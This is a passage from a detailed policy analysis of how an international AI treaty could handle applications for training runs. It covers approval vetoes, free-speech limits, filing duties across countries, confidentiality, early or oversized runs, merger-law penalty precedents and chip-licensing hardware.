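Suppose an American company applies to use 5 × 10²³ FLOP to train a model that designs batteries. Its code contains only listed techniques, and the inspectors have seen all the data they asked for. A Chinese company is working on a competing model and needs six more months to finish it. The Chinese government tells its inspector not to sign the approval.

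Under the MIRI draft, that is enough to stop the run, and China can block any ruling against its inspector. The US government could retaliate by refusing Chinese runs, and fear of this would probably discourage routine abuse. It would deter China less if China had few applications pending, or if it thought stopping this particular model was worth the retaliation. A smaller country can't make this threat, since its inspectors don't approve anyone's runs.

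If a council of fifteen decided by majority vote, China would need seven other members to withhold support in order to block a decision. That would be difficult, but possible if many of them depend on Chinese trade.

Independent technical review with a right of appeal limits this abuse most. The Chinese inspector could still object, but would have to cite a published ground and submit evidence. If the inspector claimed that the company had withheld data, a panel with no American or Chinese members could check the access log, find that the company had provided access to every file, and allow the run.

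An inspector seeking an advantage would then choose the vaguest ground available, because nobody can settle from logs whether a safety case is adequate or a model might become dangerous. To prevent such refusals, a treaty needs narrow grounds as well as a suitable voting rule. One compromise would let either inspector suspend a run immediately for a fault that others can check, such as a false declaration of its size, and give the panel a few days to confirm it. Objections that depend on judgement would go to the panel before they could stop a run.

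This arrangement would take a useful power from China, whose veto lets it act on intelligence that it can't show to a panel, or on a suspicion that later proves correct. Scher and colleagues want to prevent human extinction, and for that aim, losing some useful battery models is a minor loss if it ensures that no dangerous run goes ahead. Their rule is harder to justify in a treaty with more modest aims.

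### What an applicant could demand

The MIRI draft doesn't require inspectors to give written reasons when they refuse a run. The company may therefore not know whether to change its code, improve its security or give up. Written reasons would also give an appeal panel something to examine, and published criteria would let the panel compare the refusal with earlier cases.

An appeal must be able to change the outcome. It offers little protection if the panel can only ask the same inspector to reconsider. But a panel that can approve a run itself needs enough technical staff to take responsibility for the decision. If a company's plans are sensitive to delay, the panel's time limit may matter as much as its powers.

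In the United States in 2026, review without such safeguards quickly became controversial, even though it concerned the release of models and not their training. In June, President Trump signed an executive order creating a nominally voluntary testing programme. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that it became an involuntary approval system. The administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT 5.6 to a few US companies at the government's request.

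The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also describes the arrangement as de facto licensing. It accepts that the government should be able to restrict a model temporarily, but wants Congress to establish clear procedures, mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. It also suggests letting Congress overrule a restriction.

### Whether a training licence restrains speech

In the United States, the Constitution might require some of these safeguards. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens. A treaty would not override these protections. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), a plurality of the Supreme Court concluded that an agreement with a foreign country cannot give the government powers that the Constitution forbids.

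It is unsettled whether the amendment covers training at all. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not a model's parameters, which instruct a machine. They rely partly on *Bernstein v. US Department of State*, in which a researcher challenged a rule that required a licence to export his encryption program. The courts ruled for him on code that people could read, but the case never reached the Supreme Court, and the rulings bind no court today.

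Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that a company makes expressive choices when it selects training data, sets a model's objectives and designs its guardrails, much as an editor chooses what to publish. Barthold also argues that the public has a right to receive the resulting ideas, whatever their source. By this argument, refusing to approve a training run because of its data would be like stopping a newspaper because of its articles.

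If the amendment does apply, the outcome depends largely on the type of restraint. The government can rarely justify a direct ban on publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to let it stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read that case as requiring the government to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a lower court blocked a magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

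According to Mark and Scher, a system that licenses speech needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to judicial review, and the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal. Courts may demand less if the rule is unrelated to what the speaker wants to express. Mark and Scher write mainly about the release of models, but their definition of approval regulation includes control over training, and they expect courts to uphold such a system if Congress designs it carefully.

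Courts would probably review some grounds for refusal more strictly than others. A cap on compute and a requirement to protect a model's parameters from theft both apply regardless of what the model will output, so a court would probably ask only whether they serve an important public interest in a reasonable way. If a regulator refused a run because the model might produce instructions for making a biological weapon, a company could argue that the refusal targets the content of speech. The government would then have to show that its rule is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think it could sometimes succeed, because the Supreme Court has accepted limits on speech to counter terrorism without proof of an imminent attack.

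The burden of proof is a more awkward problem. Belfield would require developers to show that their runs are safe, but if training counts as protected speech, the government might have to show that a run is dangerous. Since nobody can reliably forecast dangerous abilities, whichever side has the burden will often lose. A cap or a technique list would avoid much of this problem, because the government would have to prove only the size of the run or the contents of its code.

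The MIRI draft's foreign veto would be even harder to defend. An American court can review a decision by an American agency, but it can't order a Chinese inspector to sign an approval or explain a refusal. Congress could have an American agency make the final decision and consider the Chinese inspector's objection as evidence. A court could then review that decision, but China would lose the veto that was meant to assure it that American runs are safe.

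## Who files and who sees the filing

The Brazilian company in the earlier example trained its model at home, so Brazil clearly had to file. But a developer may rent chips in one country from an operator based in another, so a treaty has to specify who files in such cases. The choice also affects how far reviewers can trust the filing, since developers and operators know different things about the same run.

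### Four possible applicants

| Who files | What it knows | What it can hide | Whom the treaty can hold responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The run's purpose, method, data and planned size | Chips it rents elsewhere, or a larger run than it declares | The developer's country |
| Operator | Chips, hours, power use and the customer's name | Chips or hours missing from its records | The country where the chips are |
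| State Party for both | What the two companies tell it and what its own inspectors find | A run that the government supports | The State Party itself |
| Developer and operator separately | Both sets of facts | What the two companies agree to hide | Both countries |

A developer knows the most about its run and also has the strongest motive to understate it. If the developer rents chips from two operators and names only one, its filing will not reveal the other.

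An operator has less reason to lie about a customer's run but sees little of it. It can count chips and measure electricity, but it may have promised not to look at the customer's code. Scher and Thiergart think that if a determined state wanted to hide what chips were doing, it would be difficult to work it out from measurements such as power use. An operator could therefore truthfully report that 1,000 chips were busy for a month without knowing whether they trained a new model or answered users' questions with an old one.

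A government can compel both companies to answer and compare their answers, but it can also lie on their behalf. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared its own weapons programme. It later amended the declaration twenty times, adding a production plant and four research facilities, according to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2025). In late 2024, shortly before the Syrian government fell, the OPCW still could not consider the declaration accurate and complete.

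Separate filings help only if the two companies are independent. Google trains models in its own data centres, so it would write both filings for those runs.

### Why an application passes through a government

A treaty binds countries, not companies, so each State Party has to pass a law that makes companies file and penalises those that don't. According to the OPCW, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to adopt such laws and to name a National Authority to deal with the OPCW and other members.

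US companies that export the most tightly controlled chemicals, for example, must notify BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, at least 45 days before sending any amount to another member country. The US government then forwards the notice to the OPCW, which must receive it at least 30 days before the shipment. The national step can therefore add up to 15 days to the exporter's wait. An AI treaty that gave reviewers 30 days would need to start the clock when the international body received the filing, and set a separate deadline for the national authority to forward it. Otherwise a government could use up the review period, or block a company it disliked by not forwarding its application.

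Some countries join a treaty but never pass the laws needed to carry it out. By July 2023, 26 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, 128 of its 193 members had legislation covering all the initial measures that the OPCW (2024) tracks, while 32 had none. If a developer in a country without such a law failed to file under an AI treaty, the country would be in breach of the treaty but the developer might not have broken any law. This gap matters less while a few countries host most large data centres, but it would give developers a reason to move.

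A treaty can let companies apply to the international body themselves, as seabed miners do. But those miners need a state to sponsor them, so a government is still accountable for the applicant.

### How the proposals divide the duty

The book draft on the If Anyone Builds It website and the MIRI draft both require the State Party to report runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction". Neither requires the developer to file with the international body.

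The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues could give the technical body a second source of information about a run. Under its article on monitoring chips, the body can require operators to declare what their chips are doing. It can also have some of the declared work repeated to check whether the results match. A government that understated a run would then risk being contradicted by the operator. But these methods are optional, and the technical body could choose others.

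Under the plan on the Keep the Future Human website, hardware custodians would report separately from the developer to both their home country's agency and an international office. Later, the hardware would also send reports directly to the international office, giving it a record that no company or government had written.

ControlAI proposes separate licences for training and compute, under which the developer and the data centre operator would each answer to a national regulator for the information they control. But the compute licence would cover the data centre's capacity, not a particular run, so the regulator would have to check the operator's customer records to find out who had used the chips and when.

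ControlAI's two thresholds work well together when a training run uses a single site. A data centre just below the 10¹⁷ FLOP per second at which an operator needs a licence would take more than six years to complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run at half speed. A developer that could link forty such sites efficiently would need only 58 days, and none of the forty operators would need a licence or have to check its customers. Scher and Thiergart warn that improvements in distributed training could make such arrangements practical, and that a treaty may therefore have to monitor fairly small data centres.

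### One run, three countries

Suppose a Canadian developer rents 1,000 H100s in Norway from an American cloud company for a training run large enough to need a filing.

| Who must file | In this case | Gap or double filing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The Canadian company, through Canada | Nobody files if Canada is outside the treaty, and Norway may not know about the run |
| Operator | The American company, through Norway or the United States | Both countries may demand a filing, or each may leave it to the other |
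| State Party | Canada, Norway or the United States | Anything from no filings to three |
| Developer and operator separately | The Canadian company through Canada, the American company through Norway | Two filings by design, which need a shared reference number |

The phrase "within its jurisdiction" in the two MIRI-related drafts doesn't settle which State Party must report a run. If a Canadian developer trains a model in a Norwegian data centre on chips owned by a US company, all three countries have jurisdiction over part of the run. If all three report it, the technical body may count it three times. If each assumes that another will report it, the run may start without any notification, and no country will clearly be to blame.

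Scher and colleagues saw this problem in their draft's article on restricted research, which bars a State Party from assisting prohibited work, including by hosting it or providing chips. Their commentary gives the example of a company in one country that hires someone in another to operate chips in a third. Each country must then prevent its own part of the work. The article on training has no similar clause, but adding one could make each country responsible for ensuring that somebody had filed.

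Under the Keep the Future Human plan, the Canadian authority would register or approve the run, because it has jurisdiction over the developer. If the American company counts as the custodian, it would report to the United States and the international office. Norway, where the chips are, might hear from neither company. ControlAI's proposal would probably require a Canadian training licence and a Norwegian compute licence, but it doesn't specify whether Norway would recognise the Canadian one.

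Belfield's proposal comes closest to covering all three countries. He wants governments to oversee frontier training both on their own territory and by companies headquartered there, which would cover Norway and Canada. American companies would also report large computing jobs for foreign customers, so the United States would learn of the run from the cloud company. The drawbacks are repeated paperwork and three regulators that might disagree.

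The simplest division would have the developer's country file the plan and the host country file the record of chips. If Canada had not joined the treaty, Norway could require the developer to file through the Norwegian authority before getting access to the chips. The MIRI draft partly covers this case. It lets companies from non-member countries rent chips in member countries, because inspectors would still monitor the chips. Its commentary suggests that members could ban such rentals if necessary.

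### Comparing two filings

Suppose the Canadian developer declares a run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ and takes about 19 days on its 1,000 chips at half speed. The cloud company separately reports that the developer has rented the chips for 60 days. At the same speed, the chips could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time.

Neither filing looks suspicious alone. The developer's filing describes a run that reviewers could approve, and the operator's describes an ordinary rental. Comparing the two reveals 41 days of the rental that the run doesn't explain. The developer may have an innocent reason, such as using the chips afterwards to run its finished model for customers, but inspectors now know to ask about those days.

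Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, lets inspectors check the entries, and shows that the time left over is too short for a violation. Here the chips would reach the cap after about 23 days of training, so the companies would have to show that the chips did something else for about 37 of the 60 days. Inspectors could test the register by repeating some of the work in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak it, though Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order".

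The comparison works best with hours and numbers of chips, which both companies can know. If the developer's chips ran at 30% of full speed instead of 50%, the same rental would yield 40% fewer FLOP, so two honest companies could give very different figures for the size of the run.

A developer would need the operator to falsify its records too, or would have to rent the extra chips under another name, to get a false declaration past this check. A treaty could make renting under another name harder by requiring every large rental to carry either the reference number of a developer's filing or a statement that the customer will not train a model. Belfield adds a third record, from auditors who send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to reply in time may be busy with an unannounced run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the computation.

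Chemical weapons inspectors have long compared paired filings, with discouraging results. When one member of the Chemical Weapons Convention exports certain chemicals to another, both declare the annual total. For 2019, members declared 817 transfers above the reporting thresholds, and the two countries' figures disagreed in 581 (71%), according to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022). Rates in earlier years were similar.

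Many of these mismatches have ordinary explanations. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) warns that "1,500 tonnes" means one and a half tonnes in some countries and fifteen hundred in others. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January appears in different years' declarations. Some exporters name a country that the goods only passed through, and some governments don't know what enters their free ports. Countries also have different rules for what to count. In one of the guidance's examples, the exporting country declares 1.2 tonnes of a chemical and the importing country 2.6 tonnes, because each leaves out companies whose own trade falls below the threshold. The OPCW (2017) found that differences between national rules were the most common cause of mismatches.

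Because honest errors are so common, a mismatch is weak evidence of cheating, and a cheat can pass off a false figure as a mistake. At the same rate, ten thousand training runs a year would give inspectors about 7,100 mismatches to investigate, while Belfield's five to twenty frontier runs would give them at most about fourteen. An AI treaty could also avoid many of the errors seen in chemical declarations by setting one form, one set of units and one rule for what counts before anyone files.

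AI filings would also have to arrive much sooner than chemical ones. Britain sent the OPCW the declaration of its 2024 chemical activities on 18 March 2025, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*. That met the convention's deadline, but a filing on the same schedule would report a January 2024 training run about a year after it ended. The body would need to compare the developer's plan with the operator's booking before the run started, then check the metered hours while the chips were running.

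### When a rival reads the application

A company that only has to give notice can keep its training method secret. Prior approval may require it to show reviewers its code and data, and some of them may work for the government of a competitor's home country.

In the book draft, the agency keeps filings to itself unless it decides that a run violates the treaty. It then gives every member enough information to judge independently. This protects the developer well, but other countries have to trust the agency until it reports a violation. If its staff miss a violation, nobody else can see the filing to catch it.

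The MIRI draft gives priority to assuring the United States and China, and requires the technical body to give both governments everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. A filing about the Canadian developer's run would therefore reach the governments of the countries where many of the developer's strongest competitors are based. The draft also requires precautions to protect commercial secrets, but in practice these would keep the developer's secrets from everyone except those two governments, whose companies could use them best.

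If inspectors read the code on site and take no copies, less information can leak, but they can still remember an idea. The MIRI draft's list of permitted techniques reduces this risk, because code for an approved run should contain only known methods. The developer would mainly be exposing its data and how it combined those methods. Under a treaty that allowed frontier training, the code might contain a very valuable unpublished method, which an inspector could learn in a few minutes of reading.

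The Chemical Weapons Convention protects companies' secrets in more detail than either AI draft. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, the organisation may request only the minimum information it needs, and a member country can designate what it submits as confidential. Plans and photographs needed only for inspecting one site can be kept locked up there. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and a country receives thirty days' notice before an employee gets access to confidential information about it. The OPCW (2008) judges how sensitive an item is by how much its disclosure could damage a country or a company and what advantage it could give someone else. By that test, an unpublished training method would rank far above the address of a well-known data centre.

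These confidentiality rules can keep a fact out of official reports for decades. The OPCW's report on 2024 names seven of the eight countries that declared chemical weapons and calls the eighth "a State Party", at that country's request. Outsiders widely believe it is South Korea. Inspectors still verified the destruction of all eight countries' declared stockpiles.

The remedies for leaked secrets are weaker. The Director-General must investigate when a member alleges a breach, and can waive a staff member's immunity in serious cases. But the organisation is not liable for leaks by its staff, so a company could have to bear its own losses even if the culprit is punished.

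An AI treaty could follow the convention in separating what members see from what stays on site. Every member routinely receives the others' annual declarations, while more sensitive papers can remain at the plant. For a training run, all members could see the developer's name, the location, the dates and the number of chip-hours, which are enough to compare the two filings, while the code and data would stay in the data centre.

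The rules for staff would be harder to copy. OPCW inspectors are forbidden to pass what they learn to any state, including their own. That rule would not suit the MIRI draft, because the United States and China each rely on their own inspectors to tell them whether the other is complying. The treaty could instead forbid the two governments to share filings with their own companies. Scher and colleagues point to a similar practice among intelligence services, which don't share what an ally has told them without the ally's permission. A developer would have little chance of proving that a government had shared its filing, since a competitor could always claim to have had the same idea itself.

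Military training runs would pose a further problem for the MIRI draft. Its article on monitoring chips allows sensitive sites to rely more on automated checks and admit foreign inspectors less often. But medium-sized runs at those sites would still need on-site approval from American and Chinese inspectors. A defence ministry that wanted to do such a run on secret data would have to admit inspectors from both countries, obtain an exemption that either government could veto, or shrink the run to below 10²² FLOP.

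## Runs that start early, change or exceed their declared size

A developer files a plan, but the run can begin before the answer comes, grow past its declared size or switch to another method. Some runs will have no filing at all, and others will already be under way when the treaty takes effect. If drafters add nothing to the basic rules, the results are roughly these:

| Case | Under notification | Under prior approval |
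|---|---|---|
| Under way when the treaty takes effect | The developer files late and keeps training | Training stops unless the treaty exempts the run or the body approves it |
| Started during review | The developer has given too little notice but keeps training | The run is unlawful from its first step |
| Never filed | The developer has broken the duty to file and can repair this by filing | The run is unlawful, and the body has no application to decide |
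| Grows past its declared size | The developer corrects the notice | The extra training has no approval |
| Changes method midway | The developer corrects the notice | Small changes may have approval in advance, and larger ones need a new decision |

### When a run begins

No one can tell whether a run started early unless the treaty defines when a run starts. Suppose the company with 20,000 H100s trains small trial models in February, starts the main run on 1 March and begins reinforcement learning in May. A lawyer could argue that the run began at any of these three points.

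*Article II* of the book draft defines a training run to also include large searches for the best training settings, and the MIRI draft uses the same definition. The definition therefore covers all the company's work from February to May, but it doesn't specify where one run ends and the next begins.

Under one workable test, a run would begin with the first update to parameters that the finished model inherits. Training a trial model usually wouldn't count, because the developer starts it from random numbers and discards it after the trial. In the example, the run begins on 1 March, and the reinforcement learning in May continues it. If the company instead kept training one of its February models, the start would move back to February.

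This test does not restrict trial runs, so they need a separate size limit. Otherwise a company waiting for approval could train a nearly full-size "trial", learn which settings work, discard the model and repeat the run faster once it had permission. Under the two MIRI-related drafts, any trial above 10²² FLOP would need its own filing. With a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a trial of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would not be reviewed.

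European merger law also separates preparation from an early start. Before the authorities had cleared their merger with Ernst & Young, KPMG's Danish firms gave notice that they would leave KPMG's international network. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that giving notice did not break the ban on early mergers, because it did not contribute to the change of control. By the same reasoning, a developer awaiting approval could buy chips and clean data, but could not update parameters that it meant to keep.

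### Adding up linked runs

A developer can get around any threshold by splitting one run into pieces, unless the treaty counts the pieces together. A hundred runs of 9.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, each continuing from the last, would produce a model trained with 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP without the developer filing anything. The MIRI draft applies its caps to "any training run" and "any post-training run", and neither it nor the book draft has a rule for adding up linked runs.

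The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* have the most complete rule for counting training compute. Fine-tuning adds to the total of the model it starts from. If a developer trains a small model on a large model's output (distillation), the large model's training compute counts toward the small model's total. A small model trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP on the output of a 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP model would count as 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Trial models that people reject do not count, so a company could train ten models, keep the best and declare only that one.

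The MIRI draft could not adopt this rule unchanged, because nobody could then fine-tune an older model that already exceeds the draft's main cap. Its separate cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training of such models allows some fine-tuning but has the same gap. Ten rounds of 9 × 10²² FLOP each would add nine times the permitted amount to one model. To close the gap, the cap would have to cover all the training a model had received since the treaty took effect.

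Different companies may also carry out successive rounds of training. One could fine-tune a public model and publish the result for another to train further, with each honestly declaring its own share. A filing would therefore have to name the model the run starts from and include that model's total training compute in the new total.

Hardware might eventually keep this count. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposal by Petrie and colleagues in which a secure processor beside each AI chip attaches a "receipt" to every intermediate result. An auditor could trace the receipts back to the random numbers where training began and add up the FLOP in between. This would show when a run started and how large it was, but such processors are not yet available. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that a simpler limit on each chip would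 not be enough, because developers could still split a large run into many small ones.

### Runs already under way when the treaty takes effect

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not by default bind a country in relation to acts that took place, or situations that ended, before it took effect. A ban would therefore apply to the rest of a run still in progress on that date, but it would be too late to meet a duty to report the run before it started.

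Neither draft has a transitional rule for such runs. The closest clause treats any training of an AI "created before" the treaty as post-training, which makes it subject to the 10²³ cap. It is unclear whether a partly trained model counts as created.

Whether a checkpoint counts as an existing AI determines whether the Brazilian company can finish its run. Suppose the treaty takes effect ten days into the three-week run of 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, when the company has done about 2.2 × 10²³. If the checkpoint counts, the company may add only 10²³ FLOP, which takes less than five days, and must then stop well short of its planned total. If it does not count, the company may complete the run once American and Chinese inspectors approve. The run on 20,000 chips exceeds the main cap by its second day, so it must stop within three hours if its checkpoint counts as an existing AI and immediately if it does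 not.

Exempting all existing runs would encourage developers to start before the deadline. If governments signed a treaty in January and it took effect in July, the company with 20,000 chips could start and finish its 58-day run in between. Countries can agree to apply part of a treaty provisionally from the day they sign it, which would remove most of the advantage of starting early. The plan in Keep the Future Human opens with a US request to stop "any new AI training runs" that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, and includes no such request for runs already in progress.

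The transition is easier under a notification regime, because developers can list their current runs within a few weeks without stopping them. Under either regime, inspectors need to know how far each run had progressed on the day the treaty took effect. The MIRI draft gives countries 120 days to locate and register their larger clusters, twice as long as the run on 20,000 chips would take. A developer could file a digital fingerprint of its latest checkpoint on the day the treaty takes effect. If it later claimed that most of the training happened before then, inspectors could ask for the checkpoint that matches the fingerprint.

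### Stopping an unapproved run

Under both drafts, a State Party that discovers a non-compliant run above the thresholds must report and halt it, and the run may resume only if the international body approves. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues adds that this duty applies however the Party discovers the run, "through the Party's own verification efforts or otherwise", so a country can't ignore a run because a foreign intelligence service found it first.

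Read literally, the clause also covers approved runs, since every run that needs approval is above the lower threshold. It is presumably meant to cover only runs without approval. The country must halt the run, not the treaty body, which can order a pause only when there are signs of worrying capabilities or behaviour. A run that started early and showed no such signs would continue until its government stopped it.

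If a developer starts a run during review, the body already has the code and the plan and can finish its work while the run is halted. If the developer never filed, the body has to begin its review from nothing and also ask what else the developer has concealed. It makes sense to punish concealment more heavily, but the clause treats both kinds of early start alike.

Elsewhere the drafts are much harsher. Both presume that anyone who trains beyond the treaty's limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. The MIRI draft allows other countries to respond with measures ranging from sanctions to cyberattacks and military strikes, if these are necessary and proportionate. A university lab that accidentally crosses 10²² FLOP might fall under the same presumption as a secret project a thousand times larger, and only the proportionality requirement would distinguish the two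 cases.

A notification treaty could adopt a milder version of the halt. If inspectors found an unannounced run, the developer would have to pause it until they had filed and any notice period had passed. The body would then have to let the run continue. This would give developers a reason to file on time without giving anyone a veto.

### Runs that grow or change midway

A developer may extend a run for ordinary reasons. If the model is still improving when the planned text runs out, more training may be the cheapest way to make it better. Chip failures also force developers to return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat work, so the chips may perform more FLOP than the finished model needed.

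The MIRI draft calls for an estimate of the total FLOP but doesn't specify what happens if the run exceeds it. Suppose the Brazilian company reaches 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP and keeps training. The run is still below the cap, and the company may believe that its approval covers the whole run. Its 512 chips would take another 24 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which is enough time for someone to notice and object. A cluster of 20,000 chips would do the same computation in about 15 hours.

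A treaty could let a run exceed its declared size by a margin, perhaps 10%, beyond which approval would lapse unless the developer had applied for more. The margin should cover repeated work and honest errors in the estimate. It should not apply at the cap, or developers would treat the cap as 10% higher than it is. Under notification, the developer would have to correct its filing once a run exceeded the same margin.

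Changes of method are harder to measure. If training becomes unstable, engineers may have to act within hours to reduce the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Both drafts therefore have the treaty body approve a set of small modifications in advance, and the developer reports them when it uses them. The list might permit smaller adjustments and a different batch size, but not a new architecture or virology papers added to the training data.

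Neither draft states what a developer must do to make a larger change. Under the MIRI draft, an unlisted technique would break the rules on methods, but a new dataset might not. A safer rule would require a halt and a new decision before any change outside the approved set. The switch from pre-training to reinforcement learning is a natural point for such a halt, since the model then starts to take actions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, supports requiring structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The duty would then apply to continuing a run as well as starting one.

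### What happens to the early work

Suppose the company with 20,000 chips applies on 1 February to a body that may approve runs of this size, then starts the run on 20 February without waiting for a decision. Inspectors stop it on 2 March, after it has used 8.5 × 10²⁴ of its planned 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The body approves the run on 10 April. A company that had waited until then to start would finish on 7 June.

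| Remedy | What happens to this company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pause and keep the checkpoint | It resumes on 10 April and finishes on 28 May | It gains ten days |
| Count the early work against it | It starts again with 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 5 × 10²⁵ | The body needs a reliable record of the early work |
| Fine | It resumes from the checkpoint and pays | A rich company may accept the price |
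| Delete the model | It starts again and finishes on 7 June | Nobody can prove that no copy survives |
| Suspend access to chips | It finishes later than if it had waited | Harmless work on the same chips stops too |

Late approval therefore rewards an early start if the company keeps its checkpoint. The company gains whatever training it did before inspectors arrived, and in a close race ten days of training may be worth more to it than avoiding a fine. If the body refuses the run, the company still has a partly trained model, which it might continue training elsewhere.

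The checkpoint can also make approval more likely. Reviewers could test it, so they would know more about the unlawful run than about an honest applicant's plan. They can hardly ignore evidence that the model is dangerous, but a treaty could bar the developer from citing good results from an early run in its application.

Allowing training to resume only from the last lawful checkpoint would, in most cases, remove the reward for breaking the rules. If a run outgrew its declared size or changed its method, the developer would go back to the checkpoint saved just before that happened and lose only the unauthorised part. A run that started early has no lawful checkpoint and would have to begin again. The developer would still keep what it learned about which settings work, but a fine could offset that advantage.

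Regulators have ordered the deletion of models before. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. The MIRI draft's open-ended list of remedies includes extra monitoring, the surrender of AI hardware and calls for sanctions, but does not mention deleting a model.

Suspending access to chips hurts a developer that wants to keep training, but it can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. If the developer rents its chips, the data centre operator loses income, and other customers who share the hardware may lose service. The suspension should apply wherever the developer rents chips, or the developer will move to another data centre.

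Severe penalties can also backfire, because a treaty relies on developers and governments to report their own mistakes. A lab that expects to lose its model and its chips over a miscounted run will be tempted to say nothing. Reducing the penalty for those who report first would help, provided they still have to return to the last lawful checkpoint.

### Fines for closing a merger too soon

For decades, merger authorities have punished companies for acting on a merger before it is cleared. In the EU, the fine can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. In the United States, it was up to $53,088 a day in 2025.

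| Case | What the companies did before clearance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Flakeboard and SierraPine (US, 2014) | Closed a SierraPine mill and moved its customers to Flakeboard | $3.8 million, plus $1.15 million in profits |
| Altice and PT Portugal (EU, 2018) | Gave Altice a veto over ordinary business decisions, which it sometimes used | €124.5 million, which the courts cut to about €115 million |
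| Canon and Toshiba Medical Systems (EU, 2019) | Used a temporary buyer to complete part of the purchase | €28 million |
| Illumina and GRAIL (EU, 2023) | Closed the deal during an in-depth review | €432 million, later withdrawn |
| XCL, Verdun and EP Energy (US, 2025) | Let the buyers take over EP's operations and halt new drilling | $5.6 million |

The Altice case best shows that later approval need not excuse an early start. The European Commission fined Altice three years after clearing its purchase with conditions, and imposed separate fines for failing to notify in time and for acting without clearance. An AI treaty could likewise treat a missing notice and a missing approval as separate violations.

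Canon's two-step purchase of Toshiba's medical business resembles a training run split into parts. A temporary buyer first took 95% of the shares for €800, while Canon paid €5.28 billion for the remaining 5% and an option to buy the rest. Canon used the option after the merger was cleared. The European Commission treated both steps as one merger, which meant Canon had begun it before clearance. Treaty inspectors would need the same power to treat linked training runs as one.

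Illumina's purchase of GRAIL shows why a company might accept a fine for going ahead without approval. Illumina, which makes DNA-sequencing machines, bought the cancer-test developer in August 2021 while the European Commission was still investigating the deal. The Commission concluded that Illumina had weighed the likely fine against the fee it would owe if the deal collapsed and the profit it could expect from going ahead. In 2024 the EU's top court ruled that the Commission had lacked the authority to review the merger, and the Commission withdrew the fine. An AI developer might take the same risk if a treaty left it unclear which runs were covered.

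American daily fines would do little to deter a large training run. Ten days at the 2025 maximum come to about $530,000. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, the 20,000 chips cost $9.6 million over the same period, so the fine would add less than 6% to the cost. A fine based on a percentage of turnover would be a stronger deterrent, but Illumina's came almost two years after the deal, and a training run that started early would be long over by then.

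### Chips that wait for a licence

Hardware could prevent some early starts. In the scheme that Al Ramiah and colleagues call offline licensing, each chip has a budget of FLOP and counts the operations it performs. When the budget runs out, the chip stops or slows sharply until its user supplies a new licence. The licence is a small file, and the chip checks that an approved authority has digitally signed it. Someone can deliver it on a memory stick, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection. Intel already sells server processors with features that customers unlock in a similar way.

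For the run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, each of the 20,000 chips would need a budget of 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Under prior approval, the treaty body would sign the licences on the day it approved the run. Under notification, the authority could issue them automatically once it received the filing, so the same hardware would work under either regime. *Chapter 8* of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* suggests small budgets, so that the authority can halt the work at any time by withholding the next licence.

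However, a simple counter can't distinguish training from ordinary use. The company's chips need some budget to serve existing models while it waits for approval, and it could use that budget to start training early. With a day's budget at half speed, the 20,000 chips could perform 8.5 × 10²³ FLOP. An hour's budget would cut that to 3.6 × 10²², but someone would have to renew the licences 24 times a day.

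Slow connections between groups of chips are a cruder lock. Training usually requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and links to the outside that are too slow for training. They think this would take only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors could let the operator install faster cables once the body approved the run. But Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research from Google DeepMind in which distributed training needed a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, so slow links may not prevent training for long.

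How soon licensed chips could be ready depends on who might try to tamper with them. Aguirre writes that the relevant chips already have what a first version needs. Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that a version based on firmware, the software built into a chip, could be ready within a year, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low. That level of resistance might be enough against a company whose own government enforces the rule.

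It would not be enough against a government. Scher and colleagues rely on estimates by Aarne and colleagues that ideal security against a state cheating in secret would take two to five years to develop. In late 2025, at least a year after those estimates, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress. Fitting the devices to existing chips might then take another one or two years. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about one secure add-on, which engineers could probably design and test in less than two years. Until such hardware exists, the MIRI draft relies on inspectors in the data centre.

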